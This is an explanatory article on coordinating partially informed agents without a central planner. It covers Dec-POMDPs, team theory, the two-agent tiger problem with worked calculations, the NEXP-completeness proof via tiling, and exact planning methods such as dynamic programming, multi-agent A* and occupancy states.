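# Coordinating many partially informed agents without a central planner

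## What does it mean to coordinate with only a partial view?

Decentralised coordination is the problem of getting several decision-makers to pursue one goal when each sees only part of the situation and nobody directs them while they act. In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a robot, a network router, a program or a person. Economists began studying the problem mathematically in the 1950s, and control engineers extended it to systems that change over time. Since 2000, artificial intelligence researchers have mostly modelled it as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.

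*A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) gives a standard example in which two robots clear rubbish from an office. One robot can carry a small bin, but a large bin takes both. Each robot knows its own battery level and gets a rough reading of the bins close by. The robots cannot see each other at a distance, and constant radio contact would overload the office network and drain their batteries. Suppose one robot is next to a large bin that looks full. It should wait only if the other robot is coming, but the other robot does not know that the bin is full. Coordination is difficult even though the robots have the same goal, because neither knows what the other knows.

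### From one agent to several

The simplest ancestor of the model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which a single agent acts step by step in a world that changes partly by chance. At each step the agent sees the state, meaning everything about the world that affects what happens next, and picks an action. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action, not on anything that happened earlier (the Markov property). The agent also receives a reward, a number that depends on the state and the action. Its goal is to maximize the expected total reward over a set number of steps, called the horizon. A policy for an MDP can be a lookup table that gives an action for each state and number of steps left.

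In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent gets an observation instead of seeing the state. The observation may be wrong, or it may look the same in two situations that call for different actions. The agent can partly make up for this by remembering what it has observed and done. From that history it can work out a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states, and update it by Bayes' rule after each new observation. The belief is as good as the full history for choosing the next action. An agent that reasons this way will sometimes use a step just to gather information, because a sharper belief helps it choose better actions later.

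*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) extended the POMDP to several agents who each receive their own observations. Oliehoek and Amato's version of the definition is a tuple, or ordered list, of nine elements. The right-hand column applies this definition to the two robots.

| Element | Meaning | In the office |
|---|---|---|
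| D | the set of agents | the two robots |
| S | the set of states | robot positions, battery levels, rubbish in each bin |
| A | the set of joint actions, each made up of one action per agent | moving, picking up a bin, recharging |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and the joint action | how far a robot really moves, how fast bins fill |
| Ω | the set of joint observations, each made up of one observation per agent | own battery and position, plus whatever is in sensor range |
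| O | the probability of each joint observation, given the joint action and the state it led to | how reliable the sensors are |
| R | the reward for each joint action in each state | large for emptying a full large bin together, small for a small bin, negative for a flat battery or an overflowing bin |
| h | the horizon | the length of the shift |
| b₀ | the probability of each starting state | how full the bins are likely to be at the start |

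At each step, every agent chooses an action from its own set, and the choices together make up the joint action. The state then changes, and the environment produces one joint observation. Each agent receives only its own component of it, so no agent sees what the others did unless its observations reveal it.

The whole team shares a single reward. Seuken and Zilberstein (2005), in *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, use this to distinguish the model from related games in which every player has a private payoff. The agents don't see the reward as they act, because a reward can reveal something about the hidden state, and the model requires anything an agent may learn to be part of its observations. The model also treats messages as ordinary actions and observations. For example, two robots have a channel if one can mark a blackboard and the other can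 see the mark. How useful such a channel is depends on the problem.

What an agent has to go on is its local history: everything it has observed and done so far. For agent i at step t this is the sequence

(o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where every o and a is agent i's own. A local policy is a rule that assigns an action to each local history the agent might have. A joint policy π is one local policy for each agent, and its value is the expected total reward when all of them follow it:

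V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(sₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁) ],

where a now stands for the joint action and the expectation runs over everything chance decides, starting from b₀. Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding a joint policy with the highest value. Randomising does not help: Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, prove that at least one of the best joint policies is deterministic.

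The model is difficult because each agent's action may depend only on its own local history. Without that restriction, the problem becomes a familiar one. With only one agent, a Dec-POMDP is a POMDP. If every agent can see the state, the team can act as a single controller. If the agents could share all their observations instantly and without penalty, they could form a joint belief and act on it, which is again a POMDP. They still might not know the true state, because their combined observations can be noisy. Agents in a Dec-POMDP cannot compute this joint belief while they act, because it depends on actions and observations they never see.

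### Teams before computers

The idea that an organisation's problem may come from differences in what its members know, rather than in what they want, is older than the model. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) proposed beginning the scientific study of organisations with "a particularly simple form of organization which we call a team". Its members have the same interests but make different decisions based on different information. Roy Radner worked out much of the mathematics in 1962 for teams whose members each decide once, and he and Marschak published a book on the theory in 1972.

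In *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, Arrow (1982) considers several managers who each hold a stock of a different resource. A joint product needs equal amounts of all the resources, so output equals the smallest contribution. Anything a manager holds back has some lesser value in another use. If the managers knew every stock, each would contribute an amount equal to the smallest one. But each knows only their own. Arrow shows that, if the stocks vary independently, the best rule is for each manager to contribute everything they have up to a common ceiling and hold back the rest.

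For example, if there are two managers, each stock is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a unit held back is worth a quarter of a unit of output, Arrow's formula puts the ceiling at 50. With that ceiling, the team earns about 35.4 on average. It would earn 25 if the managers never produced jointly, 33.3 if they always contributed everything, and 41.7 if they knew each other's stocks. A well-chosen rule therefore recovers some of the loss from missing information, but no rule can close the remaining gap of about 6.3 while each manager knows only their own stock.

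Arrow's managers decide once, but Hans Witsenhausen extended the subject to systems in which today's decisions change tomorrow's situation. *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) traces the field back to him and to Marschak and Radner. Control theorists describe such a system by its information structure, meaning who knows what about the system and when. At one extreme, every controller knows everything the others have seen and done. In between, controllers might share this information after a delay or at regular intervals. The Dec-POMDP as defined above is at the other extreme, where agents share nothing beyond what each can pick up through its own observations.

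Bernstein and colleagues brought these questions into the MDP framework that AI researchers already used, and proved that finding the best joint policy is much harder than planning for a single agent. Their model, the Dec-POMDP, is still in use. For instance, *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) models a team of language-model agents as a Dec-POMDP in which each agent keeps its own context and responds based on its own history.

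### Three senses of "no central planner"

When people call a group of agents "decentralised" or say it has no central planner, they may mean that no controller directs the agents while they act, that nobody worked out the agents' policies together beforehand, or that the agents have no single designer, as with products from competing companies. These conditions don't always hold together, and classical Dec-POMDP work assumes only the first.

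In the founding papers, planning is explicitly centralized. Bernstein and colleagues describe their subject as "centralized planning for distributed agents". In the set-up of Oliehoek and colleagues, a planner with access to the entire model computes a joint policy offline and gives each agent its part to carry out. In *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (2003), Nair, Tambe and colleagues add that at run time the agents know each other's policies, but not each other's observations or actions. Such agents are like two officers who drew up their orders together before losing radio contact. Team theory also assumes joint planning. In Arrow's formulation, the team chooses the decision rules of all its members together and in advance.

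Research on zero-shot coordination studies agents without a joint plan, which are developed separately and first meet when they have to work together. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of self-driving cars from Waymo, Tesla and Wayve meeting on the road. One of its experiments pairs two policies that the same language model wrote independently, so the partners have a common origin but no common plan. Another pairs agents built on different models. Even in zero-shot coordination, the developers may agree in advance on a general learning rule, provided it is not specific to the task.

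The classical model still gives an upper bound on how well agents who never planned together can do. Their behavior amounts to some joint policy, or a random mixture of several, so on average they cannot do better than the best joint policy. The classical theory does not address how far short of it they fall.

### Two agents and a tiger

The field's most popular small example comes from Nair and colleagues, who adapted it from a single-agent puzzle. Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and a treasure is behind the other, and both arrangements are equally likely. At each step, each agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door, but it cannot see what its partner does.

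If both agents listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other, and the tiger stays where it is. If either agent opens a door, the game starts over with the tiger behind a random door, and what the agents hear at that step is unrelated to the tiger's position. The agents do not notice the treasure, the attack or the restart. The rewards below are the same in Nair and colleagues' paper and in Oliehoek and Amato's textbook.

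| What the agents do | Joint reward |
|---|---|
| both listen | −2 |
| both open the safe door | +20 |
| both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| they open different doors | −100 |
| one opens the safe door, the other listens | +9 |
| one opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

Listening carries a penalty of 1 per agent, which explains the +9 and −101. The rewards favour acting together even when the agents are wrong, since the penalty for opening the tiger's door together is half that for opening different doors.

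Suppose both agents have listened once, and one of them heard the tiger on the left. It believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. To decide what to do, it also has to consider what its partner probably heard. The two agents heard the same side if both were right or both were wrong, which has probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. So they hear different sides about a quarter of the time, and neither can tell when this has happened.

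Should each agent trust its ears and open the opposite door? With probability 0.7225 both are right and the team earns 20. With probability 0.0225 both are wrong and it loses 50. With the remaining probability of 0.255 they open different doors and lose 100. The expected reward is

0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100 ≈ −12.2.

Listening again is better, with a reward of −2. Having one agent open a door while the other listens is also worse than listening again, because its expected reward is 0.85 × 9 − 0.15 × 101 = −7.5.

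If the game lasts just two steps, the best the agents can do is listen twice and never open anything, for a total of −4. At the second step each agent has nine possible rules (one of three actions for each of two sounds), which makes 81 pairs of rules, and none of them scores better than both agents listening whatever they heard. The game ends before the agents can use what they hear the second time, so they listen then only because opening would score worse on average.

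Now let the agents tell each other what they heard before the second step. If they heard the same side, the tiger is there with probability 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.97, and both open the other door. If they heard different sides, the two sounds cancel out and both listen again. The second step is now worth

0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 2 ≈ 12.8,

and after subtracting 2 for the first round of listening the total is about 10.8, against −4 with separate views.

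The first two terms of this last sum are the same as in the sum for agents who each act only on what they heard themselves, because agents with pooled information still open the same doors when they heard the same thing. The entire increase from −12.2 to 12.8 comes from the cases in which the agents heard different things. Pooling lets them recognize these cases, so they lose 2 instead of 100.

With a third step, the agents can get part of this benefit without communicating. Both listen twice, and each opens a door at the third step only if it heard the tiger on the same side both times. Otherwise, it listens again. The chance that they open different doors drops from 25.5% to about 3%, and the joint policy's expected total reward is about 5.2.

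This only works because each agent knows the other's policy. If the partner had opened a door at the second step, the game would have restarted, and an agent that was listening would have had no way to tell. The tiger might have moved since the first sound, and the second sound would have been uninformative. An agent can safely combine the two sounds only if it knows that its partner will not open a door before the third step.

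## Why is planning for a team harder than planning for one agent?

A single agent in a POMDP can discard its history and plan using only its belief about the state. A member of a team cannot do this, because the model gives the probabilities of the next state and observations only for joint actions, and the agent knows only its own action. Even a correct belief about the state would not be enough to choose an action, since the reward also depends on what the agent's partners do next.

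In the tiger problem, suppose both agents have listened once and one step remains. One agent heard the tiger on the left, so it believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is there. The table gives this agent's expected reward for each action with each of three partners, all of which ignore what they heard.

| The partner | Listen | Open left | Open right |
|---|---|---|---|
| always listens | **−2** | −84.5 | −7.5 |
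| always opens right | −7.5 | −100 | **9.5** |
| always opens left | −84.5 | **−39.5** | −100 |

The agent's belief is the same in every row, but its best action is different each time. If the partner is certain to open the left door, the agent should open it too, even though the tiger is probably behind it.

Most partners do act on what they heard, so the agent has to consider that as well. Oliehoek and Amato describe a multiagent belief, which is a probability distribution over pairs of a state and the partner's future policy. Suppose the partner opens the door opposite the sound it heard. The agent then gives probability 0.7225 to "tiger left, partner opens right", 0.0225 to "tiger right, partner opens right", and 0.1275 to each of the two cases in which the partner opens the left door. From these probabilities, it can calculate that listening (−7.5) is better than opening the right door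 (−12.2).

But nobody can calculate these numbers without knowing the partner's policy, which the problem description doesn't include. The planner has to find that policy, and the best one depends in turn on the first agent's policy. Multiagent beliefs therefore help a planner work out what one agent should do if the other follows a given policy, but the planner still has to search for a joint policy. Oliehoek and Amato knew of no summary that could replace an individual history the way a belief does for a single agent, although a planner can safely merge some histories.

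### Counting the policies

A deterministic policy only has to specify an agent's action after each sequence of observations, since the agent can work out its own past actions from the policy. In the tiger problem, each agent has three possible actions and hears nothing before its first one. With two steps, a policy specifies a first action, an action after hearing the tiger on the left and an action after hearing it on the right. Each agent therefore has 3³ = 27 policies, and the team has 27² = 729 joint policies. With three steps, there are seven possible observation sequences (one empty, two of length one and four of length two), so each agent has 3⁷ = 2,187 policies and the team has about 4.8 million joint policies.

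In general, if each of n agents has |A| actions and |O| observations (at least two), the number of deterministic joint policies for horizon h is

|A|^( n × (|O|^h − 1) / (|O| − 1) ).

The number grows doubly exponentially with the horizon. In the tiger problem, each extra step squares the number and multiplies the result by nine. The last column below is for another standard test problem, in which two robots push small boxes alone and large boxes together. Each robot has four actions and five observations.

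| Horizon | Tiger | Box pushing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 729 | 1.7 × 10⁷ |
| 3 | 4,782,969 | 2.1 × 10³⁷ |
| 4 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 7.0 × 10¹⁸⁷ |
| 6 | 1.3 × 10⁶⁰ | 2.0 × 10⁴⁷⁰³ |

Planning for a team can be harder than planning for a single controller even when the team has fewer possible policies. In the tiger problem, a controller with pooled information has nine joint actions and four joint observations, which give it about 10²⁰ deterministic policies at horizon 3, compared with the team's 4.8 million. The controller's problem is still easier because it can decide each case separately. At the last step of the two-step game, for example, it picks the best of the nine joint actions for each of the four combinations of sounds.

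Agents with separate views must each act without knowing what the others observed. An agent that heard the tiger on the left must act the same way whether its partner heard it on the left or the right. Changing its action to improve one case also changes what it does in the other, and whether the change helps overall depends on the partner's rule. The planner therefore has to compare whole pairs of rules, one for each agent.

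### P, PSPACE and NEXP

A clever method might still avoid most of these comparisons. Complexity theory studies how quickly the work must grow as the description of a problem gets longer. Its standard classes contain yes-or-no questions, so Bernstein and colleagues ask whether any joint policy has a value of at least some threshold K. Finding the best joint policy is at least as hard as answering this question.

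The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE contains the problems it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXP contains the problems it can solve in exponential time. NEXP contains the problems for which it can check a correct solution in exponential time, though finding that solution may take longer. Each class contains the ones before it.

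A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be quickly translated into it. If it also belongs to the class, it is complete for the class, which makes it one of the hardest problems there. In 1987, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that when the horizon is shorter than the number of states, planning is P-complete for an MDP and PSPACE-complete for a POMDP. In 2000, Bernstein and colleagues proved that under the same condition, planning for a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents is NEXP-complete.

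Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP are different, so no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. Bernstein and colleagues could not say the same of POMDPs, because nobody had proved that P and PSPACE are different. It would also follow that some Dec-POMDPs need more than exponential time if EXP and NEXP are different. Most complexity theorists believe they are, but a proof would also settle whether P equals NP (the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time). That question was still open in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026).

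### The tiling proof

A problem can be proved NEXP-hard by translating a known NEXP-complete problem into it. Bernstein and colleagues used tiling. The input is a set of tile types, rules for which types may sit side by side or one above the other, and a grid size n. The task is to decide whether tiles can fill the n × n grid without breaking a rule, with a particular type in the top left corner. This is hard because the input gives n in binary, so 21 digits can specify a grid about a million cells wide, which has about a trillion cells.

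In the Dec-POMDP that Bernstein and colleagues built from a tiling problem, coin flips pick two positions in the grid, one bit at a time. One agent sees the bits of the first position and the other sees the bits of the second. Each agent then names a tile type for its position. The team gets a reward of 0 if the answers pass all of the following checks, and −1 otherwise:

- If the positions are the same, the agents named the same type.
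- If the first position is the top left corner, the first agent named the required type.
- If the second position is directly to the right of the first, the types may sit side by side.
- If the second position is directly below the first, the types may sit one above the other.

If a consistent tiling exists, the agents can agree on it in advance, answer from it and always get a reward of 0. Conversely, suppose some joint policy has an expected reward of 0. Since no reward is above 0, the agents must pass the checks for every pair of positions the coin flips could produce. Passing the first check means both agents answer from the same tiling, and passing the other three means that tiling is consistent. The best joint policy therefore has an expected reward of 0 exactly when a consistent tiling exists. A fast method for Dec-POMDPs would also be a fast method for tiling, and so for every problem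 in NEXP.

This argument only works if the translation is quick, which rules out a Dec-POMDP with a separate state for every pair of positions. The million-wide grid would need about 10²⁴ states. Bernstein and colleagues avoid this by keeping the full positions only in the agents' own histories. The state contains just the latest bit, the number of bits so far, and enough information to tell at the end whether the positions are equal or adjacent and whether the first is the corner. That information can be updated bit by bit with very little memory, much as people add long numbers one column at a time.

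A small example shows why separate views matter. A 2 × 2 grid must be filled with tiles of types A to E, with A in the top left corner. The only pairs allowed are A–B and C–D side by side, and A over C and B over E vertically. The top right tile must then be B and the bottom left tile must be C. The bottom right tile would have to be D to fit beside C and E to fit under B, so no consistent tiling exists.

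Agents with pooled information would pass every check. They would answer C and D for the bottom row, and B and E for the right-hand column. But an agent that sees only "bottom right" has to pick one answer without knowing its partner's position. If both agents always answer D there, they fail for one of the 16 equally likely pairs of positions, and their expected reward is −1/16, which is the best any joint policy can achieve.

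NEXP-completeness also requires that the problem belong to NEXP. It does if the horizon is shorter than the number of states, because a joint policy can then be written down and evaluated in at most exponential time. Without that limit, a short description could specify a horizon so long that a policy might take more than exponential time to write down. The problem would still be NEXP-hard, but it might not belong to NEXP.

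### When the agents together see everything

In the 2000 construction, part of the state is hidden from both agents, so it was unclear whether the difficulty came from hidden information or from dividing information between agents. The test case is the decentralised Markov decision process (Dec-MDP), a Dec-POMDP in which the agents' combined observations always reveal the state.

In 2000, Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for three or more agents is NEXP-hard even when the agents' pooled observations reveal the state. To the two-agent problem, they added a third agent that sees the whole state but has only one action, which affects nothing. The pooled observations then reveal the state, but the other two agents face the same problem as before. The two-agent case stayed open until 2002, when they proved in the journal version that it is NEXP-hard too.

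The two-agent case is difficult because at least one agent has to see each part of the state, including whether the two positions are adjacent. An agent that knew whether they were adjacent before naming a tile could adapt its answer, so in the 2002 construction the agents name their tiles first. They then repeat their positions bit by bit, and the process uses these bits to determine whether the positions are equal or adjacent.

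A joint policy can be worth 0 only if the agents repeat their positions truthfully. Before drawing the positions, the process picks one bit of each to check later, and repeating that bit wrongly loses a point. Only an agent's partner sees which of the agent's bits will be checked, so any lie risks a penalty.

The partner sees the checked bit. If that bit differs from the same bit of the partner's own position, the partner knows that the two positions differ, and it may be able to depart from the shared tiling safely. But two neighbouring positions in a row or column share one coordinate, so they agree on at least one bit. When the process happens to check bits on which the positions agree, neither agent can rule out that the other has the same position, and both must answer from a single tiling. Every rule of the tiling problem comes up in cases like these.

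Oliehoek and Amato conclude that planning for a team is hard because the agents are distributed, not only because the state is hidden. Letting a single agent see the state reduces its planning problem from PSPACE-complete to P-complete. But a team's problem is no easier in the worst case even when the agents' combined observations reveal the state.

### Nearly optimal plans and endless horizons

The tiling proof may seem to depend on an unreasonable demand for perfection. The million-wide grid has 2⁸⁰ pairs of positions, so a joint policy that fails for only one of them has an expected reward of −1/2⁸⁰, which for most purposes would be as good as 0.

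But accepting a fixed error does not make the general problem easier. Raising the penalty for failing a check from 1 to 2⁸¹, which takes only 82 binary digits to write, makes any joint policy that fails for even one pair worth −2 or less. A planner guaranteed to come within 1 of the best value would then return a policy worth at least −1 if a consistent tiling exists, and −2 or less if not. We could therefore use the policy's value to tell whether a consistent tiling exists.

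Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003), in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, studied approximation by modelling agents as the provers in a multi-prover interactive protocol. In such a protocol, a checker with limited computing time puts random questions to provers who cannot talk to each other, much as a detective might interview two suspects in separate rooms. Complexity theorists had already proved that two provers can convince a checker of the "yes" answers to exactly the problems in NEXP. If the true answer is "no", the checker catches them with high probability, so the difference between the two cases is not a matter of one unlucky pair of questions. As Oliehoek and Amato state the result, finding a joint policy π with

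V(π) ≥ V(π*) − ε,

where π* is the best joint policy and ε is a fixed positive number, is also NEXP-complete.

With an infinite horizon, whether any joint policy reaches a given value is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case, however long it runs. This is already true for a single agent. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved it for POMDPs in 1999, under several ways of adding up rewards, and every POMDP is also a Dec-POMDP. The problem is also undecidable for two-agent Dec-MDPs, because adding an agent that sees the state but cannot affect anything turns a POMDP into a two-agent Dec-MDP.

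Useful planning for long horizons is still possible despite undecidability. If rewards are discounted by a constant factor per step, those after some finite time add up to very little. A planner can ignore them and solve the finite problem that remains. Lengthening the finite horizon can make the error arbitrarily small, but it also makes planning harder.

### What do worst-case results imply?

NEXP-hardness describes the worst case across all Dec-POMDPs, including those built to encode tiling problems, so a particular problem may be much easier. A laptop can check all 4.8 million joint policies of the three-step tiger game, and *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) identifies classes of team problems that are easier, some of them solvable in polynomial time. The theorem does not imply that typical problems are easy, and it does not determine how large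 a problem must be before it becomes impractical, which depends on the problem and the method.

The theorem does rule out a general shortcut that researchers might have hoped for before 2000, namely converting a Dec-POMDP to a POMDP and solving it with existing methods. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) reviews exact conversions to single-agent models. These conversions don't remove the difficulty, because the single agent in the new model has to plan over a much larger set of states.

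In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which many lower bounds had assumed. It held that the time needed to solve a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time grows more slowly than that. But growth rates can mean little in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer. The refutation does not affect the proof that P and NEXP differ, or settle whether EXP and NEXP do. Still, a widely trusted assumption about hardness turned out to be false, which is a reason to be less sure that Dec-POMDPs need more than exponential time than that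 they need more than polynomial time.

The same theorem applies to more capable planners, because it covers every algorithm. They may still find much better plans for problems people care about, by spotting structure or guessing well, but they cannot raise the value of the best plan. In the two-step tiger game, even an agent that reasons perfectly does not know what its partner heard, and the best joint policy is worth −4 no matter how well the planner searches.

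Better information, whether from communication or more accurate hearing, can raise that value because it changes the problem. If each agent heard the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.95 instead of 0.85, acting on what they heard would earn the team about 8.4 on average at the second step, instead of losing 12.2.

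## How are team plans computed?

The twelve-step tiger game has about 4 × 10³⁹⁰⁷ deterministic joint policies. Koops, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A∗ for Dec-POMDPs*, found the best one in under 13 minutes on a single desktop processor. Like other exact methods, their algorithm rules out huge groups of joint policies without evaluating each one. Approximate methods handle longer horizons and larger problems, but they don't guarantee the best plan.

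### Working backwards from the last step

Dynamic programming solves the last step first and then works backwards. Eric Hansen, Daniel Bernstein and Shlomo Zilberstein extended it to teams in 2004, using policy trees. A policy tree is a local policy drawn as a diagram, with an action at the root, a branch for each observation, and a smaller policy tree at the end of each branch. The planner proceeds as follows:

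1. List each agent's one-step trees, which are just its actions.
2. Discard every dominated tree. A tree is dominated if, for every probability distribution over states and the partner's remaining trees, the agent has another tree that does at least as well.
3. Repeat this for each agent in turn until nothing more can go, since shortening one agent's list can make some of its partner's trees dominated.
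4. Build all trees that are one step longer, by choosing a root action and attaching one of the surviving trees to each observation. Then return to pruning.

Once the trees span the full horizon, the planner evaluates every remaining combination of trees under the starting distribution and picks the best. Pruning is safe because, whatever the partner does, the agent could replace any dominated part of a longer tree with something at least as good.

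In the tiger problem, none of the three one-step trees is dominated, because each action is the best reply to some partner. Each agent therefore has 3 × 3² = 27 two-step trees. The sound after a door opens is uninformative, so a tree that opens a door and then chooses a different action for each sound only has the average value of those two choices. The agent would do at least as well by always choosing the better action. This removes six of the nine trees that start by opening each door, leaving at most 15 of the 27. Each agent then has at most 3 × 15² = 675 three-step trees, compared with 2,187 without pruning.

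The method keeps a best joint policy for every possible starting distribution, which is more than most planners need. Many of the surviving trees are useful only in situations the team will never reach from its actual starting point. Storing them all takes so much memory that the method ran out before it could solve the four-step tiger game.

### Searching forwards with optimistic bounds

Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein (2012), in *MAA∗*, a paper first presented in 2005, start from the first step instead. Their method, multi-agent A∗, adapts a search algorithm that programmers often use to find routes on a map. It builds up partial joint policies, which specify what the agents do for the first few steps only. For each partial policy φ it computes

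F(φ) = V(φ) + H(φ),

where V(φ) is the expected reward over the steps already specified, and H(φ) is an upper bound on what the team can earn in the rest. The search always extends the partial policy with the highest F. It stops when it has a complete joint policy worth at least as much as the F of every alternative still open. That joint policy must be optimal, because no way of completing the alternatives could beat it.

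A planner can get an upper bound on the best achievable value by assuming that the agents will have more information than they really will. Extra information cannot lower that value, since the agents could always ignore it. This version of the problem is also easier to solve, because it is closer to planning for a single controller.

In the two-step tiger game, for example, the agents have nine possible joint actions for the first step, and each leaves 81 ways to complete the joint policy. For each first joint action, the table gives two upper bounds on the total reward. One is calculated as if the agents then saw where the tiger was, and the other as if they shared what they had heard.

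| First step | Joint actions of this kind | Expected reward at once | Bound if they see the tiger | Bound if they pool sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both listen | 1 | −2 | 18 | 10.8 |
| both open the same door | 2 | −15 | 5 | −17 |
| one opens, the other listens | 4 | −46 | −26 | −48 |
| they open different doors | 2 | −100 | −80 | −102 |

The search starts with "both listen", which has the highest bound either way, and checks its 81 completions. The best is to listen again, for a total of −4. With pooled sounds, no other first step has a bound above −17, so the search can stop without checking the other 648 of the 729 joint policies individually.

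A looser bound, computed as if the agents could see the tiger, would be 5 for opening the same door first. Because 5 is above −4, the search would have to check two more sets of 81 completions. Including the nine first steps, it would evaluate 9 + 3 × 81 = 252 pairs of policies instead of 90. Szer and colleagues used this kind of bound and also report 252.

Oliehoek and colleagues proved an ordering of several such bounds. Letting the agents see the state gives the loosest bound. Pooling all observations immediately gives a bound at least as tight, and pooling them one step late gives one at least as tight as that. In the two-step game, one-step-late pooling gives −4 for "both listen", which is the true value because the agents must make their last decision before the shared sounds arrive.

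Tighter bounds take more work to compute, and over longer horizons even the bound that assumes agents pool their observations becomes very optimistic. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) gives a best value for the eight-step tiger game of 12.2 for separate agents and 47.7 for agents who always pool what they hear. A search that uses the pooled value as its bound would fail to prune many bad branches.

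The original search took a few seconds to plan three steps of the tiger game and several hours to plan four. For four steps, it evaluated about 944 million pairs of policies, only about one in 200,000 of the possible pairs.

### Merging histories and taking smaller steps

Later work improved the search in several ways, including by merging histories that call for the same action. In 2009, Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan showed that an agent can treat two of its histories as one, without making the plan worse, if they imply the same probabilities for the state and for the other agents' histories. If both agents have only listened so far, an agent learns exactly as much from hearing left and then right as from hearing right and then left. After ten rounds of listening, an agent's 1,024 possible histories therefore merge into 11, one for each possible number of times it heard left.

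Another improvement reduced the number of options for each extension of a partial policy. In the tiger game, there are 6,561 ways to extend a two-step joint policy to three steps, and about 43 million ways to extend a three-step one to four. Koops and colleagues instead add one decision at a time, such as what the first agent does after hearing the tiger on the left twice. Each extension then has only three options, though the search needs many more extensions. It can often abandon a bad policy after a few decisions, before specifying the rest of the step.

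They also tightened the bound by pretending that the agents pool their observations once, early in the game, and then act separately again. Each possible set of pooled observations leaves a smaller Dec-POMDP, which the solver tackles in the same way. If this takes too long, the solver can stop early and use the highest bound still open in the smaller problem, which remains a valid upper bound.

The solver had one hour and 16 gigabytes of memory for each problem. The table shows some of its results. In the grid problem, two agents try to meet. In the Mars problem, two rovers visit four sites, two of which they must drill together. In the recycling problem, two robots choose whether to collect small cans, collect large cans, which takes both robots, or recharge.

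| Problem | Horizon | Best possible value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 6 | 10.38 | under 1 second |
| Tiger | 10 | 15.18 | 628 seconds |
| Tiger | 12 | 20.76 | 762 seconds |
| Box pushing | 5 | 107.73 | 6 seconds |
| Meeting on a grid | 6 | 3.72 | 96 seconds |
| Mars rovers | 9 | 24.32 | 160 seconds |
| Recycling robots | 1,500 | 4,616.48 | 113 seconds |

Before this, the longest tiger game anyone had solved exactly was six steps. Much of the improvement comes from merging histories. The solver finished the seven-step game in 2 seconds with merging but ran out of memory without it. Merging also explains why the solver can handle 1,500 steps of the recycling problem but only 12 of the tiger game. In the recycling problem, the number of distinct groups of histories stays constant however long the robots work.

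The solver is not the fastest on every problem. In a firefighting problem with three houses, it ran out of memory at seven steps, while an older version of multi-agent A∗ solved the same problem in 33 seconds. In May 2026, Al-Husseini and colleagues still described it as the state of the art for exact planning.

In the tiger problem, the best values for 6, 9 and 12 steps are exactly two, three and four times the best three-step value of 5.19. Repeating the best three-step plan is therefore optimal for these lengths, and after every three steps the agents can forget everything they have heard.

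### Turning the team into one planner

Another exact approach has the planner use an occupancy state in place of a belief. The occupancy state is a probability distribution over combinations of the state and the agents' histories at a given step. Nobody knows all the histories while the agents act, but the planner chose their policies, so it can calculate this distribution beforehand for every step. *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs* (Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues, 2016) uses the occupancy state to turn a Dec-POMDP into an MDP with a single decision-maker, the planner.

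After both agents in the tiger game have listened once, the occupancy state has eight entries. "Tiger left, both heard left" has probability 0.361, "tiger left, both heard right" has 0.011, and the two entries for "tiger left, they heard different sides" have 0.064 each. The other four have the same probabilities with left and right swapped.

What the planner chooses at each step is a joint decision rule d, which tells every agent what to do after each of its own possible histories. Write ξ(s, θ) for the probability of state s together with joint history θ, and a = d(θ) for the joint action the rule then produces. The next occupancy state is

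ξ′(s′, θao) = Σₛ ξ(s, θ) · T(s′ | s, a) · O(o | a, s′),

where θao is the old joint history with the new joint action and observation added. Nothing in this update is random. The chance events are already inside the distribution, so the planner can work out the entire sequence of occupancy states without observing anything.

The best value with k steps left therefore satisfies the usual equation for an MDP,

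Vₖ(ξ) = max over d of [ R(ξ, d) + Vₖ₋₁(ξ′) ],

where R(ξ, d) is the expected reward of using the rule d at this step. The agents can still act separately, because each part of d depends only on one agent's own history. They don't have to compute the occupancy state themselves.

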